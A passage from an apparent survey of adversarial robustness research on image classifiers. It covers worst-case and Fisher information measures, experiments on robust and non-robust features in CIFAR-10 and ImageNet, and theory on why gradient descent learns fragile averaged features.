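The same estimate can serve as a training goal. Zhu and colleagues trained an encoder with 64 outputs to maximise worst-case information on unlabelled images, then froze it and trained a small two-layer classifier on its outputs with labels. For comparison, they trained an encoder to maximise clean information. The table gives the percentage clean accuracy, followed by the percentage robust accuracy. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was $8/255$ for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

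| Encoder | Classifier | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean information | Ordinary | 58.8 / 0.2 | 97.0 / 0.0 |
| Clean information | Adversarially trained | 29.8 / 15.1 | 45.0 / 16.7 |
| Worst-case information | Ordinary | 62.5 / 14.1 | 96.7 / 10.0 |
| Worst-case information | Adversarially trained | 52.3 / 31.5 | 95.1 / 60.6 |
| Whole network trained with labels | Adversarially trained | 70.7 / 40.5 | 99.3 / 95.7 |

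Adversarially training only the classifier couldn't make up for an encoder trained on clean information. It raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to only 15.1% and halved clean accuracy. The encoder trained on worst-case information worked much better, but it also needed an adversarially trained classifier. With an ordinary classifier, robust accuracy was less than half as high on CIFAR-10 and a sixth as high on MNIST, even though the encoder kept the same amount of information under the worst perturbation.

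On CIFAR-10, worst-case training also improved clean accuracy, from 58.8% to 62.5%. It didn't on MNIST, perhaps because generalising from the training images is harder on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, adversarial training of the whole network with labels did better under attack, by 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 35 on MNIST. We would expect this if much of the information that the encoder preserves is irrelevant to the label. The attacks used at most ten PGD steps, so stronger ones would probably lower all the robust accuracies.

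### Fisher information as a substitute

Searching for the worst perturbation is expensive. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, replace the search with a penalty on Fisher information, which measures how quickly a noisy output changes as the input moves. If $T$ is the noisy output of a feature or layer and $p(t|x)$ is its distribution for input $x$, the Fisher information is

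$$\Phi(T|X)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x\log p(T|X)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Their method builds on the information bottleneck, which looks for outputs that carry a lot of information about the label and little about the input. It minimises

$$-I(T;Y)+\gamma\, I(T;X)+\beta\,\Phi(T|X),$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two penalties. A second version replaces the information terms with the squared error of the best prediction of $Y$ from $T$.

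For a linear layer with independent noise of variance 1 on each unit, the Fisher information $\Phi$ is the sum of the squared weights. The penalty is then weight decay, a common method for keeping weights small. The Fisher information also limits how much information $T$ carries about the input. If the input is a single normally distributed number with variance 1, then $I(X;T)$ is at most $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\Phi)$ bits, so a Fisher information of 3 allows at most 1 bit. No prediction computed from $T$ can have a higher Fisher information than $T$.

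One of their examples shows why the penalty can help. Each input consists of two numbers, both with a mean of $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other. Within each class, the first has a variance of 2 and the second 0.2. The most accurate linear classifier relies almost entirely on the second number. It is right 99% of the time on clean data but only about 50% against an $\ell_2$ attack of length 1.1. A classifier that weights both numbers equally is right 91% of the time on clean data and 62% under the same attack.

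A strong Fisher penalty pushes the weights towards equality. It keeps them so small that the noise added to the output drowns out the noise in the inputs. The lower variance of the second number then hardly matters, and both numbers are about equally useful. (If the penalty is too strong, the added noise drowns out the signal as well.)

When the input and the target are both Gaussian, Pensia and colleagues prove that the best features are weighted sums with Gaussian noise. The squared-error version has an especially simple solution if the input has the same variance in every direction. Let $\Sigma_{xy}$ be the matrix of covariances between the input and the target. Each eigenvector of $\Sigma_{xy}\Sigma_{xy}^\top$ is a direction in the input, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly that direction varies with the target. The best feature for direction $i$ has a ratio of signal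 variance to noise variance of

$$d_i=\begin{cases}\sqrt{\lambda_i/\beta}-1 & \text{if } \lambda_i\ge\beta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the eigenvalues are 9, 4 and 0.5 and $\beta=1$, the ratios are 2, 1 and 0. Raising $\beta$ to 4 changes them to 0.5, 0 and 0. A stronger penalty thus weakens every feature and removes the least predictive ones.

Fisher information is only a rough guide to the worst case, because it adds up the sensitivity in all directions, while an attacker needs just one. With noise of variance 1 added to each unit, the two 100-unit layers from earlier, one with orthogonal weights and one with identical weights, both have a Fisher information of 100, but an attacker can move the identical layer ten times as far. Terzi and colleagues show that, for a small $\ell_2$ budget, the damage in the worst direction depends on the largest eigenvalue of a sensitivity matrix,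 which is 1 for the orthogonal layer and 100 for the identical one. Pensia and colleagues state that a small step in any direction changes the output distribution by an amount proportional to $\Phi$, but they prove only that the change is at most that large.

The measure is also local, as Zhu and colleagues point out. It describes the effect of tiny steps, but a network that is smooth close to an image can still change sharply farther away, within the perturbation budget.

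In modest experiments on MNIST, a small network without the penalty classified only 2.6% of images correctly under a fast gradient sign method attack with a budget of 0.1. Increasing the penalty raised robust accuracy at first and then lowered it, while clean accuracy fell. Pensia and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks defeated their classifier. The results therefore support the claim that the penalty can improve robustness, but not its use as a defence.

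### Adding noise to each unit

In *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, Kim, Lee and Ro (2022) use noise to sort the units in the last convolutional layer of adversarially trained networks, separately for each image.

1. Add random noise to every unit, with a separate noise level for each one.
2. Adjust the noise levels to keep the loss on the true label low. A second term, with weight $\beta$, pulls each unit's noise towards that unit's natural variation.
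3. Call a unit robust if its final noise variance exceeds the largest natural variance of any unit, and non-robust otherwise.
4. Set one group to zero and classify the image with the other.

Accuracies for a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 were measured using groups chosen on the clean image and reused for the attacked one.

| Units kept | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 44.7% |
| Robust group | 99.9% | 99.4% |
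| Non-robust group | 34.8% | 20.6% |

The noise levels depend on the true label, so the choice of units reveals the label. A real classifier couldn't make this choice because it doesn't know the label in advance. The middle row therefore doesn't show the accuracy of a robust classifier. The robust group's clean accuracy is 20 percentage points higher than the full layer's, which suggests how much the choice itself contributes.

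The method measures something close to how much the network relies on a unit, rather than how easily an attack can move it. A unit with no influence on the answer would settle at its natural variation and count as non-robust, even if no attack could move it.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the sorting on successfully attacked images. In the same network, the non-robust group alone predicted the attacker's wrong class for 93.4% of PGD examples. They conclude that non-robust features are the main cause of adversarial examples. But the sorting had already removed the units that best supported the true label, so the remaining units could be expected to support the wrong one.

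The division also depends on $\beta$. As $\beta$ increased, fewer units counted as robust, and above 5.0 the non-robust group was more accurate than the robust group in some networks. The experiment shows that, given the label, one can find units in an attacked layer that still support the right answer, but it doesn't show that these units are robust on other images.

### Less information but better transfer

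The second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network retains enough information to reconstruct an image fairly well, even one unlike any in the training data, so the layer seems to discard very little. Terzi and colleagues start from the apparent contradiction between this result and the common view that a classifier generalises well if its layers discard everything about the input that is irrelevant to the label.

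They resolve this by measuring "effective information", the information about the input that remains after adding noise to the network's weights. Weights that barely affect the loss receive a lot of noise, and important ones receive little. The noise destroys details that the layer contains but the classifier doesn't use. They argue that adversarial training lowers the layer's Fisher information, and therefore its effective information. The details of the image can still be found in the layer, but they have little influence on the classification.

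The estimates of Zhu and colleagues seem to show the reverse. On clean images, the class scores of adversarially trained networks carried up to 1.75 nats of information, compared with 1.25 for ordinary networks. The two results don't have to conflict, since they concern different layers and make the information finite in different ways. Neither supports a claim that adversarial training lowers or raises information unless the claim specifies the noise or the estimator.

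Terzi and colleagues also tested how useful a layer is for other tasks by keeping it fixed and training a new linear classifier on it for each new data set. When the new task was sufficiently different from the original one, adversarially trained layers gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary layers, and the advantage grew with the difference between the tasks. Their accuracy on the original task was lower. They argue that adversarially trained layers preserve details that the original labels didn't require but a new task may need. This fits the reconstructions, though higher clean accuracy on a new task isn't evidence of robustness there.

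### Adding up worst cases across features

Three constructed examples show that we can't get a layer's worst-case information by adding up the worst-case information of its features. In all three, the information is about the label, and the attacker may choose a different perturbation for each input.

Two features can together retain information that each loses under its own worst perturbation. In one example, an input consists of two numbers, both equal to the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and each feature rounds one of them to the nearest of $-1$, 0 and 1. An $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget of 0.6 can move either number by more than 0.5, so that it rounds to 0, but changing both features would take a perturbation of length 0.71. The individual worst cases therefore add up to 0 bits, but the pair retains 1 bit because at least one feature always equals the label.

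This result depends on the attacked feature becoming blank. If the attacker could instead reverse either feature's sign, both labels could produce the same pair, $(+1,-1)$, and no information about the label would survive. With a third such feature, the label could again be recovered by majority vote, as in the earlier example.

If two features both equal a one-bit label and no allowed perturbation changes either one, each still carries 1 bit of information about the label under the worst perturbation. As with copies on clean data, the separate amounts add up to 2 bits, but the pair carries only 1 because both features provide the same information.

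An attack that makes two features alike can leave less information in the pair than the sum of what survives the worst attack on each feature alone. In one example, the label consists of two independent fair bits, and each feature reports one of them. The attacker can't change the second feature and can change the first only when the two bits differ. The worst attack on the first feature alone sets it at random on those inputs, which leaves half a bit of information about the label. The second feature keeps its full bit, so the separate worst cases add up to 1.5 bits. But the attacker can instead make the first feature match the second on every input, which leaves the pair with 1 bit.

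| Constructed example | Sum of separate worst cases | Joint worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Only one feature at a time | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Two robust copies | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Features that an attack makes alike | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |

The sum is a reliable lower bound if the features are independent of each other under the attack that is worst for the whole layer. Let $Z'$ be the layer's output under that attack. By the total correlation formula, independence means that the layer carries at least as much about the label as its features do in total:

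$$I(Z';Y)\;\ge\;\sum_i I(Z'_i;Y)\;\ge\;\sum_i\big(\text{worst-case information of feature } i\big).$$

The second step holds because no attack can push a feature below its own worst case. As the last example shows, the attack can make the features dependent, so independence on clean data isn't enough. A weaker condition also works: under the attack, the features must be at least as dependent among inputs with the same label as they are overall.

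Zhu and colleagues show that if a layer's units are independent given the input, as they are in a deterministic layer, the layer's information about the input is at most the sum of its units' information. This holds for any single perturbation of the data, so a perturbation that leaves every unit with little information also leaves the layer with little. But each unit's worst case may require a different perturbation, so their suggestion that each unit needs enough worst-case information of its own doesn't follow from the bound. In the example with rounded numbers, both features have zero worst-case information, yet the layer loses no information about the label.

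A layer's worst-case information about the label is never less than that of its most robust feature, because observing more features can't reduce the information that feature provides. This lower bound holds without any conditions, so a single robust unit guarantees that some information survives, even if every other unit in the layer is fragile.

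## What experiments show about robust and non-robust features in image classifiers

An ordinary image classifier could be fragile because it responds to quirks, such as accidents of its training sample, that don't help it classify new images. It could also be fragile because it uses features that do predict the label but that an attacker can reverse with a small perturbation. Better training might remove the quirks without reducing accuracy, but giving up useful features reduces it.

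In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues tested the second explanation by changing the training data and then training classifiers in the ordinary way. Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. The results are old and come from small images, but later work still builds on them, and researchers repeated the experiments as recently as 2026.

### Images rebuilt from a robust network

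The first experiment tries to produce a training set in which only robust features predict the label.

1. Train a network adversarially, and let $g(x)$ be the output of its second-to-last layer.
2. For each training image $x$, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Change the starting image by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to bring its layer output as close as possible to $g(x)$.
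4. Give the resulting image the label of $x$.

The features that the robust network uses now have nearly the same values as they had on $x$, so they still predict the label. Other features should keep their values from the starting image, whose class is unrelated to the label. This assumes that step 3 does not change the other features, which Ilyas and colleagues could not guarantee.

They then trained a new network in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images. As a control, they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features. The table gives percentage accuracy on the original test images.

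| Training | Clean | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from ordinary network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

At the smaller budget, changing only the data raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2%. Fragility therefore depends at least partly on which features the data offer, not only on gradient descent or the network's design. But the new network is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of the gap is a failure to generalise. Under attack at the smaller budget, a network trained on rebuilt images correctly classified 77.3% of those training images, but only 62.5% of rebuilt test images and 48.3% of the original test images.

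Later tests suggest that the gain is real but modest. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, used the stronger AutoAttack to test a network trained on rebuilt images. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, its robust accuracy was 19.5%, close to the original 21.9%. When trained without random flips and crops of the images, the network reached only 8.2%.

Larger attacks remove almost all of the benefit. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeats the experiment and reports 2.0% robust accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $8/255$, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. The paper attributes this to non-robust features that remain in the rebuilt images. Li and colleagues draw a different but compatible conclusion, that the data are not the only source of fragility and that training has to protect the network as well.

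### Images labelled with the attacker's target

The control in the last row of the table is perhaps the stranger result. Its rebuilt images look like their starting images, so they seem mislabeled to a person. Yet a network trained on them classifies 87.7% of normal test images correctly.

Ilyas and colleagues studied this more directly with a second kind of dataset. They took each training image, chose a target class, and used 100 steps of PGD to make an ordinary network classify the image as that class. They then gave the perturbed image the target label. A picture of a cat still looks like a cat to a person, but its label might now be "ship".

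They chose the target labels in two ways. In the random version, each image gets a random target, so its visible content no longer predicts its label. In the deterministic version, each class gets the label of the next class in the list, so every cat image is labeled "deer". The visible content then predicts the new label perfectly, but a network that relies on it will label normal cat images "deer" too.

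The table gives clean accuracy, in percent, on normal, correctly labeled test images. Restricted ImageNet, for which the budget was 3, is a set of photographs in nine broad animal classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Deterministic targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The networks also scored well above that on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, with 55% for random targets and 44% for deterministic ones, so the results don't depend on peculiarities of one test set.

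The central argument of *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) is that at least some of what the attack changes must be useful for classifying normal images. If the perturbations exploited only quirks of the first network, the second network would learn those quirks, and they would be useless on normal images.

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes an experiment that used deterministic targets and removed every picture of a cat from the training set. The network could still recognise cats in normal images because it had learned the class from perturbations on other images. It failed on frogs because cats had been the only images with the target "frog". It tended to classify frogs as trucks, the target that the attack had assigned to them.

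### Robust signals in the perturbations

A network trained on random targets might also learn from a weak signal in the robust features, because a small perturbation can change them slightly.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is 1 for cats and $-1$ for dogs. An attacker can change it by only 0.1, so it is clearly robust. With random targets, the feature starts out uncorrelated with the new label, but the attack always pushes it 0.1 towards the target, so the average product of feature and label rises from 0 to 0.1. A classifier that learns even a small positive weight on the feature will classify every normal cat and dog correctly. Leaked robust signals could therefore, in principle, explain all of the accuracy with random targets.

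Deterministic targets relabel every cat as "dog" and every dog as "cat". The average product starts at $-1$, and the attack can raise it only to $-0.9$. A classifier that uses this feature learns to associate it with the wrong class and misclassifies every normal image, so leakage can't improve its accuracy on those images.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated the size of the effect on CIFAR-10. He took ten linear features from a robust linear classifier, whose robustness he could verify exactly, and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone. The new classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on normal test images when trained with random targets and 6.8%, which is below chance, when trained with deterministic targets.

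Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which is the figure for Restricted ImageNet; the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. With 10 points subtracted from both 23.5% and 63.3% for guessing, these ten features account for about a quarter of the accuracy. This is a lower limit, because robust features from a deep network might leak much more. Goh therefore advises caution about the random version, but accepts that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy in the deterministic one.

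To check the deterministic version further, Ilyas and colleagues built the same kind of dataset by attacking an adversarially trained network, whose predictions barely changed under the small perturbations. They scored each new network against the correct labels and against labels shifted as in its training set.

| Network attacked to build the data | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
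| Ordinary | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When the perturbations carried little non-robust signal, the new network learned from the visible content and mostly predicted the shifted labels. When the perturbations came from an ordinary network, the new network relied mostly on them, even though the visible content also predicted its training labels.

Engstrom and colleagues infer that networks can prefer non-robust features to robust ones in natural settings. I think this goes a bit too far. PGD adjusts each image over 100 steps so that the attacked network classifies it as the target as strongly as possible, so the non-robust signal may well be stronger in these images than in normal photographs. The result does show that networks can learn non-robust features when robust ones are available.

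### Mixed features and copied networks

The deterministic dataset also answers Goh's earlier objection about contamination, in which a feature mixes a robust, useful signal with a fragile, useless one. An attack on such a feature reverses only the useless part, so the useful part still matches the original class. A network trained on these images would learn to connect the useful part with the wrong label and would fail on normal images, but the actual networks succeeded on them.

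Goh also looked for non-robust features that are useful in their own right. He split images of trucks and frogs into linear features, using the main directions in which the images vary. The features that respond to fine detail were both less robust and less useful, and no single feature was clearly useful but non-robust. To get such a feature, he had to add up many others, as described earlier. This suggests that a useful non-robust feature may be spread over many directions in the input, though the evidence covers only linear features.

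Eric Wallace also suggested in the same discussion that the second network may simply be copying the first (distillation). Networks can also learn useful things from unperturbed images with wrong labels, if another network produced the labels. For example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs might label a horse on grass as a frog, and a new network can learn that association from the mistake.

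Engstrom and colleagues largely agree with this account. The second network can have a different architecture, so it can't be copying weights and must be learning the features that the first network uses. These features help on normal images only if they are genuinely predictive. The objection therefore affects how the experiment should be described more than what it shows.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

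Some adversarial examples may not work by changing useful features, even if many do. In his comment *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fool one network but not other networks trained in the same way. He labelled the perturbed images with the classes the perturbations targeted and trained a new network on them, but it did not learn to classify normal images. The perturbations apparently worked because of something peculiar to the attacked network.

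In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept this result. They say they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so repairing a network's quirks won't be enough to make it robust. They also see support for their view in how rarely Nakkiran's examples fool other networks. If different networks learn similar non-robust features from the same data, an attack on those features should transfer, that is, fool networks it wasn't made for.

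Ilyas and colleagues had already found a related pattern when they trained five architectures on the deterministic dataset built from a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from this dataset, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinary network of that architecture. Five architectures are not many, but Nakkiran's dataset fits the same trend, since its adversarial examples hardly transferred and networks learned almost nothing from it.

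*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeats both kinds of experiment and tries to measure how common each kind of adversarial example is. It calls those that don't use features of the data "adversarial bugs". One way to tell these bugs from other adversarial examples is to flip, crop, rotate or recolour the attacked image slightly, as in training. With a budget of $16/255$, ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95% of the time after these changes. Examples made not to transfer kept it only 4% of the time, and 86% went back to their correct label.

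The paper's main measure uses four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights. It takes the difference between their average predictions on the original and attacked images, and divides it by the typical difference between normal images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the attack changes these networks' predictions about as much as replacing the image with one of the target class would. A value near 0 means that the attack fools only the attacked network.

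On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the successful adversarial examples at very small perturbation budgets were bugs, while at larger budgets most changed useful features. Adversarially trained networks resisted bugs well, and attackers needed a budget of around $32/255$ to change the features those networks used. Adversarial training thus seems to remove bugs and also shift the network towards more robust features.

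The measure depends on separately trained networks learning the same features. If one network has found a useful non-robust feature that the other four have missed, an attack on that feature will count as a bug. The paper itself regards the two kinds as ends of a continuous range, and acknowledges that its assumption may fail for some architectures and datasets. (A third explanation, superposition, appears in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), and a later section takes it up.)

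### Other training objectives

Li and colleagues object to the word "useful" because all the experiments so far used networks trained with labels. They argue that a real feature, such as the shape of an animal, should also help a network that learns without labels, and that a feature that helps only when a network is trained with labels is more like a shortcut.

Following Ilyas and colleagues, researchers used networks trained with labels to build robust and non-robust versions of two datasets. They then trained new networks on these images with several objectives that don't use labels. Contrastive learning rewards a network for giving similar outputs to two altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion models learn to remove added noise. The researchers then used labels to train a linear classifier on each network's outputs.

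The table shows each method's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, as a share of its accuracy with normal images.

| Training objective | Robust version | Non-robust version |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 88% | 65% |
| Contrastive learning | 78% | 7% |
| Diffusion | 86% | 14% |

On CIFAR-10, the gap for contrastive learning was smaller, at 79% against 43%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are not really useful.

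A simpler reading is that these objectives do little to reward learning non-robust features. In the non-robust version of CIFAR-10, the only signal about the label is a perturbation of length at most 0.5, added to an unrelated image. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, this changes each one by about 0.009, or two to three steps of an 8-bit image file. A network trained to fill in missing patches can do so almost perfectly without representing changes this small. Its failure shows that it did not learn the signal, but not that the signal doesn't predict the label. Under the definition Ilyas and colleagues use, a feature's usefulness does not depend on the training objective.

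Li and colleagues also report a result that the simple reading can't fully explain. They built another non-robust dataset by attacking a contrastive network. Training on it gave 41.8% accuracy with contrastive learning, but only 22.2% with labels. So contrastive learning can pick up tiny perturbations when they come from attacking another contrastive network. Networks trained with different objectives seem to learn different non-robust features.

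Adversarial examples follow the same pattern. They transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training objectives, even when the architecture was the same. The separation between objectives isn't complete, though. In one test, an attack on the full contrastive objective reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while an attack that pushed the network's output as far as possible from its output for the unmodified image reduced accuracy to 33.2%.

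### Fragile parts of larger patterns

A non-robust feature may be unrelated to what people see in an image, or it may respond to a small part of something they do see, like the texture of a dog's nose in the earlier example. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* tests the second possibility by combining the two kinds of dataset from Ilyas and colleagues.

The experiment trains networks on the random and the deterministic targets, which should make them rely on non-robust features. It then tests them on images rebuilt from a robust network, where only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks trained on random targets should do no better than chance, and those trained on deterministic targets should do worse than chance. The table gives percentage accuracy, with a range over four test sets rebuilt from networks with adversarial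 training budgets from $1/16$ to 1.

| Training targets | CIFAR-10, normal | CIFAR-10, rebuilt | ImageNet-9, normal | ImageNet-9, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 21.4–23.4 | 49.2 | 24.3–31.4 |
| Deterministic | 21.9 | 11.1–14.3 | 38.3 | 21.8–24.4 |

The results for random targets could come from leaked robust signals, so the results for deterministic targets are better evidence. With deterministic targets, accuracy on CIFAR-10 is barely above the chance level of 10%. The result on ImageNet-9, which has the same nine animal classes as Restricted ImageNet but smaller images, is harder to dismiss because accuracy is about twice the chance level of about 11%.

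The argument depends on the rebuilt images containing no ordinary non-robust features. If *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* is right that such images still contain some, the networks could be using those, and the two kinds of feature need not be related. The experiment makes entanglement plausible but can't establish it until this other explanation is ruled out.

### What slightly robust networks share with ordinary ones

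Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found more striking evidence in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, which tested whether attacks transfer between networks. They perturbed 1,000 ImageNet photographs to make a ResNet-50 assign each one to a chosen wrong class, then counted how often other networks chose the same class. Making another network choose that class is much harder than causing just any error, and success suggests that the two networks use similar information in a similar way.

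The ResNet-50 varied in robustness, from no adversarial training to adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with perturbations of up to $16/255$ in $\ell_\infty$.

| Network fooled | Ordinary source | Source budget 0.1 | Source budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| Xception | 45.9 | 77.2 | 56.1 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
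| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

VGG16 and Xception are convolutional networks like the ResNet-50. ViT and the CLIP model used here are transformers, a very different design, and CLIP was trained to match images with captions. Attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 almost never worked on the two transformers, but attacks made on a slightly robust one often did. This fits the finding of Li and colleagues that ordinary non-robust features depend on the training objective, and it also indicates that somewhat more robust features depend on it less.

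For convolutional networks, attack success peaked at a budget of about 0.1 and fell at larger budgets. Springer and colleagues suggest that a more robust source doesn't use many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks use, so attacks on it leave those features unchanged. They also tried attacks that reproduce all of a target image's activations in the second-to-last layer instead of just its class. These attacks transferred well from slightly robust networks and poorly from ordinary ones, which suggests an overlap in many features, not just a few very vulnerable ones.

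The large perturbations limit what we can learn from this about non-robust features. On a 224-by-224 colour image, a change of $16/255$ in every value has an $\ell_2$ length of about 24, or 240 times the smaller training budget. An attack this large can change features that would withstand attacks within the budgets used in the earlier experiments.

### Medical images and recent work

Most of this evidence comes from everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of small medical images, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $4/255$. Networks trained on the perturbed images did well above chance on all five. They reached 59% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where chance is 50%. (These figures give every class equal weight.)

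Mouton and colleagues attribute this accuracy to non-robust features alone. But they used only random targets, so some of the accuracy may come from leaked robust signals, as in Goh's test. Repeating the experiment with deterministic targets would show how much.

They also compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks. On the tissue slides, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 89% to 76% but raised it from 25% to 46% on images that were blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted. It helped on corrupted images in four of the five datasets. Useful non-robust features may therefore stop being useful when image quality changes, even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can also mislead ordinary networks on unmodified photographs, and identifies a set of normal test images on which robust networks do better.

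### Layers and single units

Experiments with these datasets change the training images and measure the accuracy of a whole network, so they can show that a class of features exists but not which units compute those features.

Engstrom and colleagues measured the robustness of separate layers. For each layer, they took the largest change that a small perturbation could cause in its output and divided it by the average distance between the outputs for two random images. The first few layers of VGG and AlexNet, an older convolutional network, were almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet. But their later layers were not, and their predictions are not much more robust than those of an ordinary ResNet.

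## Which features gradient descent learns, and the effect on generalisation

Experiments on image classifiers show that ordinary training can produce fragile features even when robust ones are available, but they don't show why. Several theorems offer explanations for artificial data simple enough that we can follow a network's weights through training. The explanations differ because they assume different data.

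### Units that learn the average of several clusters

*Feature Averaging* models the data as $k$ clusters with orthogonal centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ of length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. Each example is a randomly chosen centre plus normally distributed noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The positive and negative classes contain comparable numbers of clusters.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Half of the units raise the score for the positive class and half lower it. The output weights are fixed, so gradient descent trains only the hidden units, which start from very small random weights.

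A robust network for these data has one unit per cluster, and each unit has a threshold that keeps its output at zero unless the input is close to its cluster's centre. The network withstands $\ell_2$ perturbations of length proportional to $\sqrt d$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

*Feature Averaging* proves that gradient descent finds a different solution. Soon after training starts, the network classifies nearly all clean examples correctly, and the weights of every positive unit are close to a multiple of the sum of all the positive centres. The negative units likewise learn the sum of the negative centres. A perturbation of length proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$ then makes the network misclassify nearly every example, so averaging reduces robustness by a factor of about $\sqrt k$.

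For example, take $d=3{,}072$ and ten clusters, five in each class. An example at one positive centre overlaps with only one of the five centres in the positive sum, so only that centre contributes to its score. But an attacker can subtract a little of all five positive centres and add a little of all five negative ones, and all ten changes lower the score. If we ignore the noise, a perturbation of length $\sqrt{d/k}\approx 17.5$ is enough to reverse the classification. No classifier can be robust to perturbations longer than half the distance between two centres, which is 39.2. With 100 clusters, a perturbation of length 5.5 is enough to reverse the classification, but the limit for every classifier is still 39.2.

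Random noise does far less damage than the attack. The averaged network still classifies nearly every example correctly, even though the noise in each example has a length of about 55, over three times that of the attack.

In the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, averaging weak features helped against an $\ell_2$ attacker because every example contained all of the weak signals. Here each example contains only one of the centres, so averaging increases the attacker's effect more than it increases the signal.

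The proof follows the gradient for a positive unit, which is a weighted sum of the training examples that activate it. After the first step, every positive example activates every positive unit. The examples' weights in the sum stay nearly equal, because an example with a lower score gets a larger weight and catches up. Each step therefore adds about the same amount of every positive centre to every positive unit, and no unit specialises. (The negative centres remain a negligible part of these units.)

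Vardi et al. and Frei et al. had already proved that networks trained on similar data are not adversarially robust, but only in the limit of infinite training time. *Feature Averaging* covers training of realistic length and also describes the network's weights.

### Finer labels

Gradient descent learns separate features if the labels name the cluster instead of just the class. *Feature Averaging* proves this for a two-layer network with one group of ReLU units per cluster. After training on cluster labels, each unit's weights are close to a multiple of one cluster centre. Summing the predicted probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracting those of the negative clusters gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of length proportional to $\sqrt d$.

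Finer labels alone don't guarantee robustness. A network can also fit the cluster labels almost perfectly if each unit's weights are the centre of its own cluster plus the sum of all the centres in its class, but that network is as fragile as the averaged one, up to a constant factor. The result therefore depends on gradient descent, which tends to reach the robust solution when the labels are finer.

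*Feature Averaging* tests this on images by training two-layer networks on CLIP outputs for CIFAR-10, using either the ten original labels or two labels that each cover five classes. With two labels, each unit aligned about equally with all the class centres in its group, whereas with ten labels it aligned mostly with one centre. In a second test, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on ten labels and then converted to two classes were more robust than networks trained on two labels.

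The ResNet-18 test doesn't show that separate features caused the improvement, because ten labels also give the network more information about each image. The improvement is also limited, since ordinary CIFAR-10 networks train on all ten labels and still have almost no robust accuracy.

### A few strong patches and many weak ones

Networks can also learn fragile features without averaging. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2025) studies a network that can learn either a robust or a fragile feature for each class, and shows that under ordinary training the network mostly learns the fragile one.

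They divide each image into patches. Every class has a strong feature $u$ and a weak feature $v$. Each patch contains noise plus either $\alpha u$ or $\beta v$, where $\alpha$ is much larger than $\beta$. A few patches are strong and many are weak. A cat's ear might be a strong patch, and a bit of fur that looks like noise to a person might be a weak one. The $\ell_\infty$ budget is about $\beta$, so an attacker can replace the feature in every weak patch with another class's weak feature, but can barely change the strong patches.

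The model is a two-layer convolutional network that applies the same small filters to every patch and sums the responses to get a score for each class. Its activation function is a smoothed ReLU that grows with the cube of its input near zero and linearly for larger inputs.

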